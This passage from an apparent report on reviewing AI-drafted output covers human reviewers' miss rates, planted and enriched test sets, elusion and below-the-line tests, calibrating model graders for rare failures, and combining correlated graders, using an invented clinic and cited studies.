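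Finding relevant emails is a different task from finding faults in a brief, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. These figures are still useful because the reviewers had no AI draft to mislead them. They missed many documents just from reading large numbers of them and judging each one. A partner who reads one short brief closely should do better, although the wrong citations in briefs that lawyers filed before 2022 show that close reading often doesn't extend to volume numbers.

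There is less evidence on how often reviewers in finance miss errors. The closest figure is Deming's estimate that people checking bank transactions may find only half of the errors. That is one practitioner's judgement about clerical work, which is a different task from an analyst's review of a report. A bank would learn more by planting errors in a few dozen of its own reports and counting how many its reviewers miss.

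### Why people miss rare failures

In most of these tests, failures were far more common than they would be in a clinic where 1% of letters are faulty. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

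The usual explanation has two parts. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, so they may never look where the target is. They also demand more evidence before they report a target, so they may look straight at it and decide it is nothing.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change consistently. For a reviewer, this means that rare failures lead to a higher threshold for reporting a failure, which produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

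Professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%.

As a result, testing a reviewer on a convenient set of examples can lead to overpaying. Suppose the clinic tests its expert on letters of which half are failures, and measures a miss rate of 7%. By the break-even formula, the expert would be worth paying for once a missed failure costs about $4,400. If the expert then misses 30% of failures in the real queue, the true break-even loss is about $14,650, and the clinic would be overpaying if a missed failure costs anything between those two amounts.

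### Attempts to reduce the effect

Many obvious remedies have failed. Forcing people to wait before they answer or showing them half of the image at a time does little to reduce misses. In other experiments that used eye tracking, people were shown which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet, but they still missed as many rare targets.

Attempts to motivate people to miss less have had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), 4% of which contained one. After each block of images, they told some participants that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In later experiments, signing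 a pledge to do one's best reduced misses when people searched for letters of the alphabet, but not when they searched for cancers. Emphasising the medical importance of the task did help with cancers. Employers shouldn't lie to reviewers about their miss rate, but they can explain how a missed allergy might harm a patient.

A more practical method is to slip known targets into the work. Airports do this by projecting images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also helps people find the real targets. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Some blocks also included either 50 added displays that all contained a T or a run of 50 in which half did, and the students were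 told after each added display whether they had been right. They then found more of the real Ts, with no increase in false alarms.

When the students had to look for either a T or an O, the added displays mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. Eye tracking suggested that the students had learned what to look for and weren't searching more of each display. A clinic that plants letters with wrong doses may therefore make a reviewer better at spotting wrong doses but not missing allergies.

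Feedback can help or harm reviewers' detection of failures, depending on how common it makes failures seem. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each image whether they were right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback given only on planted failures has the opposite effect, since it makes failures seem more common than they are. Less frequent summaries of a reviewer's performance made no reliable difference, but this evidence comes from a single publication.

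### Planted failures or a second reader

Planting failures takes up reviewers' time, which an organisation could instead spend on having a second person read everything. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the two at equal workload. Under double reading, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with a known target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then rechecked the results, including the images in which the first person had found nothing.

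In the second experiment, which used blurred discs that resembled tumours, people found more of the real targets with the added images but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other shapes was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe therefore don't recommend a clinical trial of the method. With only seven pairs of initial observers, the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

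An organisation that fears misses might view the result more favourably, because a change in threshold is worth having when a missed failure costs thousands of times as much as a false alarm, even if the reviewer becomes no better at telling good letters from bad. In the invented clinic, adding 100 planted letters to a queue of 1,000 would raise the share of failures from 1% to 10%. At $15 a reading, they would add $1.50 to the cost of reviewing each real letter. If a missed failure costs $50,000, the planted letters pay for themselves once the expert's miss rate falls by 0.3 percentage points, ignoring any extra false alarms. If a missed failure costs $500, the miss rate would have to fall by 30 points, to zero.

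The clinic would also need a reliable way to stop the planted letters from reaching anyone.

### From images to text

None of these experiments on rare targets involved reading a clinic letter or a contract, but there are good reasons to expect a similar effect in text. The effect has appeared in tasks as different as searching for letters of the alphabet, screening baggage and watching for road hazards. A reviewer who has read 99 good clinic letters also has reason to skim the next one, which is equivalent to giving up a search early.

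But a reader often can't see a failure in a letter. Someone looking for a T knows what it looks like, whereas a reviewer can read every word of a letter without realising that an allergy is missing. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity can't be the whole explanation for poor review.

Judging whether a flaw is serious enough to stop a letter is also more like sorting than searching, and rarity can have the opposite effect on sorting. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who sees few serious failures and gets no feedback might likewise start to treat trivial flaws as serious, which would raise the false-alarm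 rate instead of the miss rate.

A reviewer's miss rate measured on a test set with many failures may not hold in a queue where failures are rare, so it needs to be measured separately there. It would be a mistake to use the rise from 7% to 30% in a calculation about letters.

### Where human review works well

Review can also remove most of the serious errors from a document. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

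| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. These are net figures, since an editor can also introduce new errors.

These results don't show that transcriptionists are better reviewers than doctors. The doctors received the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were presumably harder to spot. The transcriptionists also worked under better conditions. They normally listen to the recording as they edit, so they can check the text against it, and nearly two thirds of the notes they received contained a significant error. The doctors relied largely on memory, and half of the notes waited more than 23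 hours for a signature.

One error that both reviews missed was an omission. A doctor had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", which means only as needed. The software dropped "PRN", so the signed note listed a dose every four hours. The remaining text is an ordinary prescription, so nothing on the page would alert a reader to the omission.

The old software also made many errors that were easy to see, such as "cereal" for "serial". AI scribes write fluent sentences, so reviewers of their notes probably won't remove 91% of the errors. In *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that human review makes a meaningful difference but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

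### Time and independence

How well a reviewer does depends partly on conditions the organisation controls, the simplest of which is time. The radiologists in Shen and colleagues' experiment took 109 to 193 seconds per report. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, 1,000 letters take 75 hours. A clinic that gives one person a 40-hour week to review them allows 2.4 minutes per letter, so the reviewer will have to skim.

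Some people are both quick and accurate. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists caught 80% to 89% of planted errors, and the fastest took only 25 seconds per report. More time doesn't guarantee better review, as the failure of enforced delays shows. People seem to use extra time well when they expect to find something. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when known targets were common, and 13.5 seconds when they were rare.

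Organisations usually adopt AI drafting to save time, which also puts pressure on reviewers to check less carefully. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages leave doctors with more editing to do. A clinic probably can't have both careful review and the full time saving, because the review takes up some of the time saved.

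Reviewers can also work out part of the answer before they read the draft. A doctor who has already written down the patient's allergies and new prescriptions only has to compare them with the letter, whereas one who starts with a fluent letter has to notice that something is wrong with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar diagnostic system, in which the clinician and the AI first assess the case independently and the AI then writes a synthesis of both assessments. Deming's remedy for the bank used the same idea, with two people doing the same work separately.

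Doing the whole task twice would cancel out most of the benefit of AI drafting, but a clinic could ask doctors to work independently of the AI only where an error would do the most harm. The doctor might enter allergies and medication changes at the end of the consultation, before the draft appears, and leave the rest of the letter to the AI system. An exact check could then compare those entries with the letter. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the doctor entered it, the check would catch its absence from the letter, even though it was also missing from the hospital's records.

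## Measuring a grader's miss rate when failures are rare

A miss rate is the share of failures that a grader misses, so reading more acceptable outputs doesn't help measure it. If 1% of a clinic's letters are failures, a random sample of 500 contains about five. Catching all five doesn't establish that a grader is excellent, because one that misses a third of failures would do the same about 13% of the time.

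### How many known failures a test needs

A grader with miss rate m catches all of n independent failures with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit on m, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Once n is above about 30, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate may be as high as 3/n. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

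Before we can claim that a grader misses under 5% of failures, it has to catch 59 out of 59. The table shows how many letters an expert would have to read to find 59 failures in a random sample, and what that would cost, if 1% of letters are failures and each reading costs $15.

| Known failures, all caught | Miss rate could still be | Random letters needed | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
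| 6 | 39% | 600 | $9,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 | $45,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 5,900 | $88,500 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 | $448,500 |

The test is also hard to pass. A grader with a true miss rate of only 2% has about a 30% chance of catching all 59 failures. If the clinic allows one miss, it needs 93 failures to support the same claim.

Comparing two graders can take even more known failures. The clinic's choice between a model grader and an expert depended on whether the model misses 40% of failures and the expert 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the clinic would need about 350 known failures for each grader, or somewhat fewer if both grade the same ones.

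These figures hold only if the failures are independent. If a software update removes the allergy section from 59 letters and the grader catches them all, the clinic has learned that the grader catches that fault, but very little about whether it catches others.

### What a clean sample allows

Suppose the clinic sends 10,000 letters through a grader, and 100 of them are failures:

| | Failures | Acceptable letters | Total |
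|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Grader passes | 30 | 9,670 | 9,700 |

The grader's true miss rate is 30%, but the clinic doesn't know this. It has reviewed the flagged letters and found 70 failures. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the clinic asks an expert to read a random 300 of the 9,700 letters that passed.

About 40% of the time, the expert will find no failures. Even then, by the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the 9,700 passed letters, or 97, could be failures. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 97 ÷ (97 + 70), or 58%.

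If the expert finds a failure, the estimate jumps, because each letter in the sample represents about 32 letters. Finding one failure gives an estimated miss rate of 32%, and finding two gives 48%. A sample of 3,000 would cost $45,000, contain about nine failures and narrow the range to roughly 16% to 44%. The clinic could instead read 300 letters a month and combine the results over a year, as long as neither the scribe nor the grader changes.

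The expert's errors also affect the estimate. In the invented clinic, the expert wrongly flags 2% of good letters. Among 300 passed letters, that produces about six false findings, while there is only one real failure on average. A second person therefore has to confirm every failure the expert reports. The expert also overlooks some failures, and those the grader missed may be harder than average for a person to spot. If so, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

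A clinic that can't read thousands of randomly chosen letters can plant failures itself, look for real ones in letters where they are more likely, or read mainly the letters the grader passed.

### Planted failures

Planting serious errors in good letters, as suggested earlier, takes the least work of these methods. It requires almost no labelling, although someone should check that each altered letter really is a failure.

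The result applies only to the kinds of error that were planted. Suppose the clinic plants 30 wrong doses and 30 missing allergies, and the grader catches every wrong dose but only half of the missing allergies. Its miss rate on the test is 25%. If nine in ten real failures are missing allergies, its miss rate in use will be about 45%. To claim a miss rate under 5% for each kind of error, the clinic needs to plant 59 of each.

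Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as Fox and colleagues' experiments with clinical notes suggest. People can only plant errors they have thought of, so a perfect score on planted errors doesn't show whether the grader would catch errors nobody anticipated.

### Enriched test sets

An enriched test set contains real outputs from the kinds of cases where failures are more common. For the clinic, these might be letters about patients who take many drugs, or letters from consultations with poor audio. If 9% of such letters are failures, the expert can find 59 failures by reading about 650 letters instead of 5,900.

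The people who choose the letters must not use the grader's verdicts. In the example, suppose an expert read all 300 flagged letters, because they contain most of the failures, and 300 of the passed ones. The expert would find 70 failures in the first group and about one in the second, so the grader would seem to have missed one failure in 71. That rate is too low because the expert read only one in 32 of the passed letters. The clinic could correct this by counting each passed letter the expert read 32 times, but the estimate would again depend on one or two letters.

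Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, built an enriched set of this kind. The study tested whether a cautious prompt made four AI models less likely to give a definite diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers. Physicians had already reviewed two sets of answers, but they judged too few unsafe to estimate the grader's miss rate with any confidence.

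For a third set, Afrasyab picked 72 answers using only the question and the prompt. The questions lacked important details, and some of the prompts told the model to commit to a definite answer. Three physicians rated the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and 66 of the answers were clear enough to judge.

A majority of the physicians considered six answers unsafe, and the grader had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 1.00. It also flagged 27 of the 60 safe answers, a specificity of 0.55. Catching six out of six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%, and Afrasyab calls the estimate imprecise. When an answer counted as unsafe if at least one physician thought so, the grader caught seven of eight.

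Even with enrichment, only 9.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with roughly 2% to 7% in the earlier sets. At 9.1%, a test would need about 650 answers, each rated by three physicians, to include 59 unsafe ones.

Even the reference labels needed checking. One physician marked 5.8% of answers unsafe in one of the earlier sets, then 87.8% in the other, giving almost identical reasons for 79 of its 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded the physician's ratings for the latter set.

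The grader's false alarms affected the study's main result. When GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, the cautious prompt appeared to cut the unsafe share from 49.3% to 24.7%, a gain of 24.7 points before rounding. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the gain was only 13.1 points. Of 3,534 answers both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 as unsafe and Sonnet alone flagged 15. Physicians reviewed a sample of the answers only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. Much of the 24.7-point gain was therefore probably a drop in false alarms.

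Sonnet graded only 44 of the answers in the enriched set, and the physicians judged only one of those unsafe. Its false-alarm rate there was about 2%, but its miss rate is unknown, so these results don't show that Sonnet is the better grader for a high-stakes gate.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Before lawyers review documents for a lawsuit, they use software or a keyword search to set aside those that look irrelevant, which nobody then reads. For years, lawyers have checked random samples of these discarded documents, a method called an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, notes that elusion tests are being used alongside older methods or even replacing them, partly because randomly sampling the whole collection is so burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

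Lawyers can greatly overestimate how many of the relevant documents a search has found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may have made the searches seem more complete than they were.

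The elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that is relevant. *Review validation statistics*, a guide from the document-review software maker Relativity, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile". It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, but in the clinic example, 30 of the 9,700 passed letters are failures, so the elusion rate is 0.3%, while the miss rate is 30%. When failures are rare, even a grader that passes everything has a low elusion rate. If 1% of letters are failures, that grader's elusion rate is 1%.

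To calculate a miss rate, the clinic also needs to know how many failures the process caught. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a version of the test that samples all documents, including those people have already reviewed, to estimate both the elusion rate and the share of relevant documents found.

Sampling only the discard pile also misses mistakes by human reviewers. If a lawyer reads a relevant document and marks it irrelevant, that document never enters the pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing the pile alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and advises also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack multiply the shares found at each stage, so if software finds 85% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 85% of those,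 the whole process finds about 72%.

At the clinic, too, a sample of the letters that the grader passed can't reveal every missed failure. If the grader flags 70 of 100 failures and a clerk wrongly releases seven of those 70, the process misses 37 failures, but the sample can reveal only the 30 that the grader passed.

### Below-the-line tests in banks

Banks use software to look for transactions that may involve money laundering. The software raises an alert when a transaction scores above a threshold, and an investigator decides whether to report the transaction to the government. In a below-the-line test, investigators also examine a sample of transactions that scored just under the threshold. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

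U.S. Bank ran such tests from at least 2007. According to a statement of facts that its parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank had tested 47 items by October 2009. All were less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 led to a suspicious activity report. In November 2011, an employee wrote that for four of the monitoring rules, 30% to 80% of the sampled items had led to reports over the past year.

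Some staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. But the analysis behind that claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in the sample had crossed the threshold.

A later review of only part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for this and other failures.

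The test found the problem years before the regulator acted. An organisation that plans to sample what its grader passes should decide beforehand what result would make it change the threshold, and set aside staff to handle the extra flags.

Below-the-line tests find failures efficiently when the failures cluster near the threshold. But they don't give a miss rate, because cases just below the threshold aren't typical of everything below it. They also can't find failures that the grader scores as highly as good outputs, and model graders often score outputs with omissions that way. A clinic that tested only letters just below its threshold might never find one that omits an allergy.

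Some transactions also bypassed the software. For five years, U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through a transfer company at its branches but left these transfers out of its monitoring. The later review found over $12 million in suspicious transfers through that company in six months. A sample of passed outputs should therefore come from everything that went out, including anything that never reached the grader.

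### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

Some organisations need a grader's miss rate only to estimate what share of a system's outputs are failures. They hope to have a model grade thousands of outputs instead of paying experts to do it. The share of outputs the model flags can be far from the true failure rate, as in the earlier audit example. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect screening test gives a wrong figure for how common a disease is.

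The share of outputs that the grader flags, r, is made up of caught failures and false alarms:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for the failure rate gives the correction:

p = (r − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the same formula, written for the share of correct answers instead of failures. To estimate m and f, experts label a calibration set that the grader has also graded. In simulations with 200 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did.

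The grader in that audit has a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, so the correction turns the raw failure rate of 10.6% into (0.106 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60, or 1%, which matches the true rate.

But the clinic would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the calibration set put that rate at 9%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.6%, but at 11% it would be negative. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within one point either way, the clinic would need labels for about 3,500 good letters, and the failure rate would still be uncertain by about 1.7 points. An expert who read 3,500 random letters and counted the failures would estimate the failure rate to within about 0.3 points.

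A weak grader makes this worse. The denominator, 1 − m − f, is the rate at which the grader flags failures minus the rate at which it flags good outputs. Dividing by a small difference magnifies any error in the numerator, and the formula is undefined when the two rates are equal. One grader that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions and 32.1% of clean notes, a difference of about 0.10. With that grader, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate becomes an error of about ten points in the estimated failure rate.

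*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that another method, prediction-powered inference, gives less variable estimates. An expert labels a random sample of the outputs, and the researcher measures how far the grader's average differs from the expert's on that sample. The researcher then subtracts this difference from the grader's average on the remaining outputs. A refined version gives the grader less weight when its scores are uninformative. In the clinic's case, this version would give the grader very little weight and reduce the number of expert labels needed by only about 4%.

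### Using one calibration for several systems

A grader's error rates can safely be measured once and used for every system it grades only if it makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Reusing the rates avoids repeating calibration, which is expensive.

Suppose two scribes each produce 1% failures, and the grader misses 30% of the failures from each. It wrongly flags 10% of scribe A's good letters and 14% of scribe B's, perhaps because it penalizes B's writing style. If the clinic calibrates the grader on A and applies the same correction to both, it will estimate B's failure rate at 7.6% instead of 1%. A larger sample won't fix this, because the error comes from using A's false-alarm rate for B. Real differences can be much larger. The false-alarm rate of Fox and colleagues' grader ranged from 30% to 71% across three scribes.

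For example, if we apply the error rates from Afrasyab's enriched set to the main results, the corrected share of unsafe answers is about 8% with the standard prompt and −37% with the cautious one. A share can't be negative, so the grader must have raised false alarms less often on the cautious answers than on those in the enriched set.

A correction can even make a comparison more wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and its raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting the scores with one calibration shared by both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval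 well below zero.

Calibrating separately for each model removed that false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference, also calibrated separately, put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap for each system and treating estimates with caution when that gap is small.

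A cheaper precaution is to label a small sample from each new system and test whether the old calibration still fits. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) did this with labels from a stronger model, GPT-5, instead of experts. Their calibration held for three new systems, and the test detected that it failed for a fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful. The test would be much less sensitive for a clinic where failures are rare. A sample of 100 letters would reveal a rise in the false-alarm rate from 30% to 71%, but probably not one from 10% to 14%. It would contain about one failure, too few to detect a change in the miss rate.

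### When a model grader saves expert labels

An organisation with money for a fixed number of expert labels can spend them on calibrating a grader, or have the experts label random outputs and count the failures. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when calibration needs fewer labels for the same precision. In the notation used here, the condition is:

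[p√(m(1 − m)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]² < p(1 − p)(1 − m − f)²

The left side grows with the uncertainty about the grader's two error rates, and the right side shrinks as the grader's gap narrows. If the grader never misses a failure, the condition reduces to f < p, meaning its false-alarm rate must be lower than the failure rate. In a clinic where 1% of letters fail, such a grader would save labels only if it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of good letters. The grader with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would need about 25 times as many labels as direct counting.

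Choi and colleagues tested the condition on multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. Eight models each graded the answers of the other seven, which gives 56 pairs. Six pairs met the condition on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and none met it on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

A grader's overall accuracy did not reliably predict which pairs of grader and graded model would save labels. GPT-5.5 correctly graded 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much weaker model, and direct counting would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the grader. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct counting. About four in five of GPT-5.5's answers are right, so a grader can easily achieve high overall accuracy on them.

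Choi and colleagues then added the price of running the grader. For each of the six successful pairs, they found the price per expert label above which using the grader was cheaper overall. These break-even prices ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $15 a label, five of the six pairs would save money. These figures exclude the cost of finding enough failures to calibrate the grader, which would be a large part of the total cost in a clinic.

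In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, none of seven graders beat human-only labelling on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers, although the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model beat it. Better models may do so more often, but when failures are rare they need an extremely low false-alarm rate.

Grouping answers before sampling can also make direct counting more efficient, without a grader. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was about 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, because most of the labels went to small groups.

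These calculations concern estimating an average. A clinic that knows exactly 1% of its letters are failures still doesn't know which ones to stop. The grader that needs 25 times as many labels to estimate the average would still stop seven in ten failures if used as a gate. At a 1% failure rate, if each missed failure costs $50,000, using the gate would save an average of $350 per letter before the cost of false alarms.

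The two purposes also need different calibration sets. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the best mix for estimating the clinic's failure rate with that grader is about 65 good letters for every failure, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. A set of 660 letters in that ratio would contain ten failures, and even if the grader caught all ten, its miss rate could still be 26%.

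## Running several graders on the same output

If a model grader and an expert both read every letter, the clinic needs a rule for when they disagree. The rule can matter more than the choice of graders. The pair misses 12% of failures if one flag is enough to fail a letter, but 58% if both graders must flag it, which is worse than either grader alone.

### Either can stop a letter, or both must agree

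*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the two simplest rules for combining a pair of medical tests. The combined result is positive if at least one test is positive under the either-flags rule, but only if both are positive under the both-must-flag rule.

The clinic's model misses 40% of failures and its expert misses 30%. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to miss a failure when the model has missed it. If a flag from either one stops a letter, a failure gets out only when both miss it, which happens for 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of failures. The false alarm rate rises to 6.9%, nearly the sum of their separate rates. If both must flag a letter to stop it, the pair stops 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of failures and misses 58%, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%.

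Someone worried about missed failures wouldn't choose the second rule deliberately, but could easily build it by accident. A clinic might have the model screen every letter, send the flagged ones to the expert, and release whatever the expert clears. This looks careful and costs little, because the expert reads only about 56 letters in 1,000. But the expert never sees the failures that the model passed, and wrongly clears 30% of those it caught. An expert who knows why the model flagged a letter might wrongly clear fewer, but even a perfect expert couldn't catch the 40% of failures that the model passed.

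The table applies the earlier cost formula to each arrangement, with a loss of $50,000 per missed failure and independent errors.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 5% | $201 |
| Expert alone | 30% | 2% | $165 |
| Both read everything, either can stop a letter | 12% | 6.9% | $76 |
| Expert reads only what the model flags, and can release it | 58% | 0.1% | $291 |
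| Both read everything, a second expert settles disagreements | 26% | 0.2% | $145 |

The model alone does better than the model followed by an expert because the expert can wrongly clear failures that the model flagged. In the first row, a clerk looks up the fault named in the flag, and the formula assumes that this corrects every real failure. In the fourth row, the expert judges the whole letter afresh and may miss the failure. The last row has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the second expert wrongly clears some failures that one of the first two graders caught.

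Adding an expert while keeping the model is worth paying for once a missed failure costs more than about $5,400, compared with about $14,650 if the expert replaces the model. For a clinic that already has an expert read everything, adding the model is worthwhile once a missed failure costs more than about $300.

A second reader in breast screening can find more cancers but also send more women for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which adding a reader who could not see the first one's verdict raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. It also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 3.0% to 3.6%, or six more recalls per 1,000 women.

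### When errors are correlated

The 12% figure depends on independence, which rarely holds. If ρ is the correlation between the two graders' misses, measured among failures only, the share of failures that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With miss rates of 40% and 30% and a correlation of 0.4, both graders miss 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.2245, or about 21%, of failures. The either-flags arrangement then costs about $121 a letter instead of $76, which is still less than using the expert alone. The expert now misses 52% of the failures the model passed, not 30%, so the expert's usual miss rate is too optimistic for the letters where the clinic relies on the expert most.

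At worst, the joint miss rate is 30%, when the model misses everything the expert misses and so adds only false alarms. Correlation makes the both-must-flag rule somewhat better, because the graders catch more of the same failures. At a correlation of 0.4, that rule misses 49% of failures, which is still more than either grader misses alone.

In a medical example from Fanshawe and colleagues, a stool test caught nine of the ten bowel cancers in a group of 1,309 patients. If a repeat test made independent errors, the two together would catch 99% of cancers. But the repeat test missed the same cancer as the first, and adding it produced positive results for 48 more healthy patients. Ten cancers are too few to measure the benefit of repeating the test, but the increase in false alarms is clear.

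### Why graders miss the same failures

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

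Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The same overlap affects a single grader, which will tend to accept the drafting model's mistake if it would have made the same one.

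Graders' errors can be correlated even without shared training, because some cases are hard for all of them. Two graders that both succeed on easy letters and fail on difficult ones will agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, a point made in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). The cause of the correlation doesn't change how many failures the clinic misses, but it does change the remedy. A grader from another company might not share a gap in the first one's training, but no grader can recover a word that the recording failed to pick up.

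A reviewer who sees the first verdict may also follow it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the mammograms of 1.12 million women in England, each read by two people. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no reason to recall her, hiding the verdict made almost no difference.

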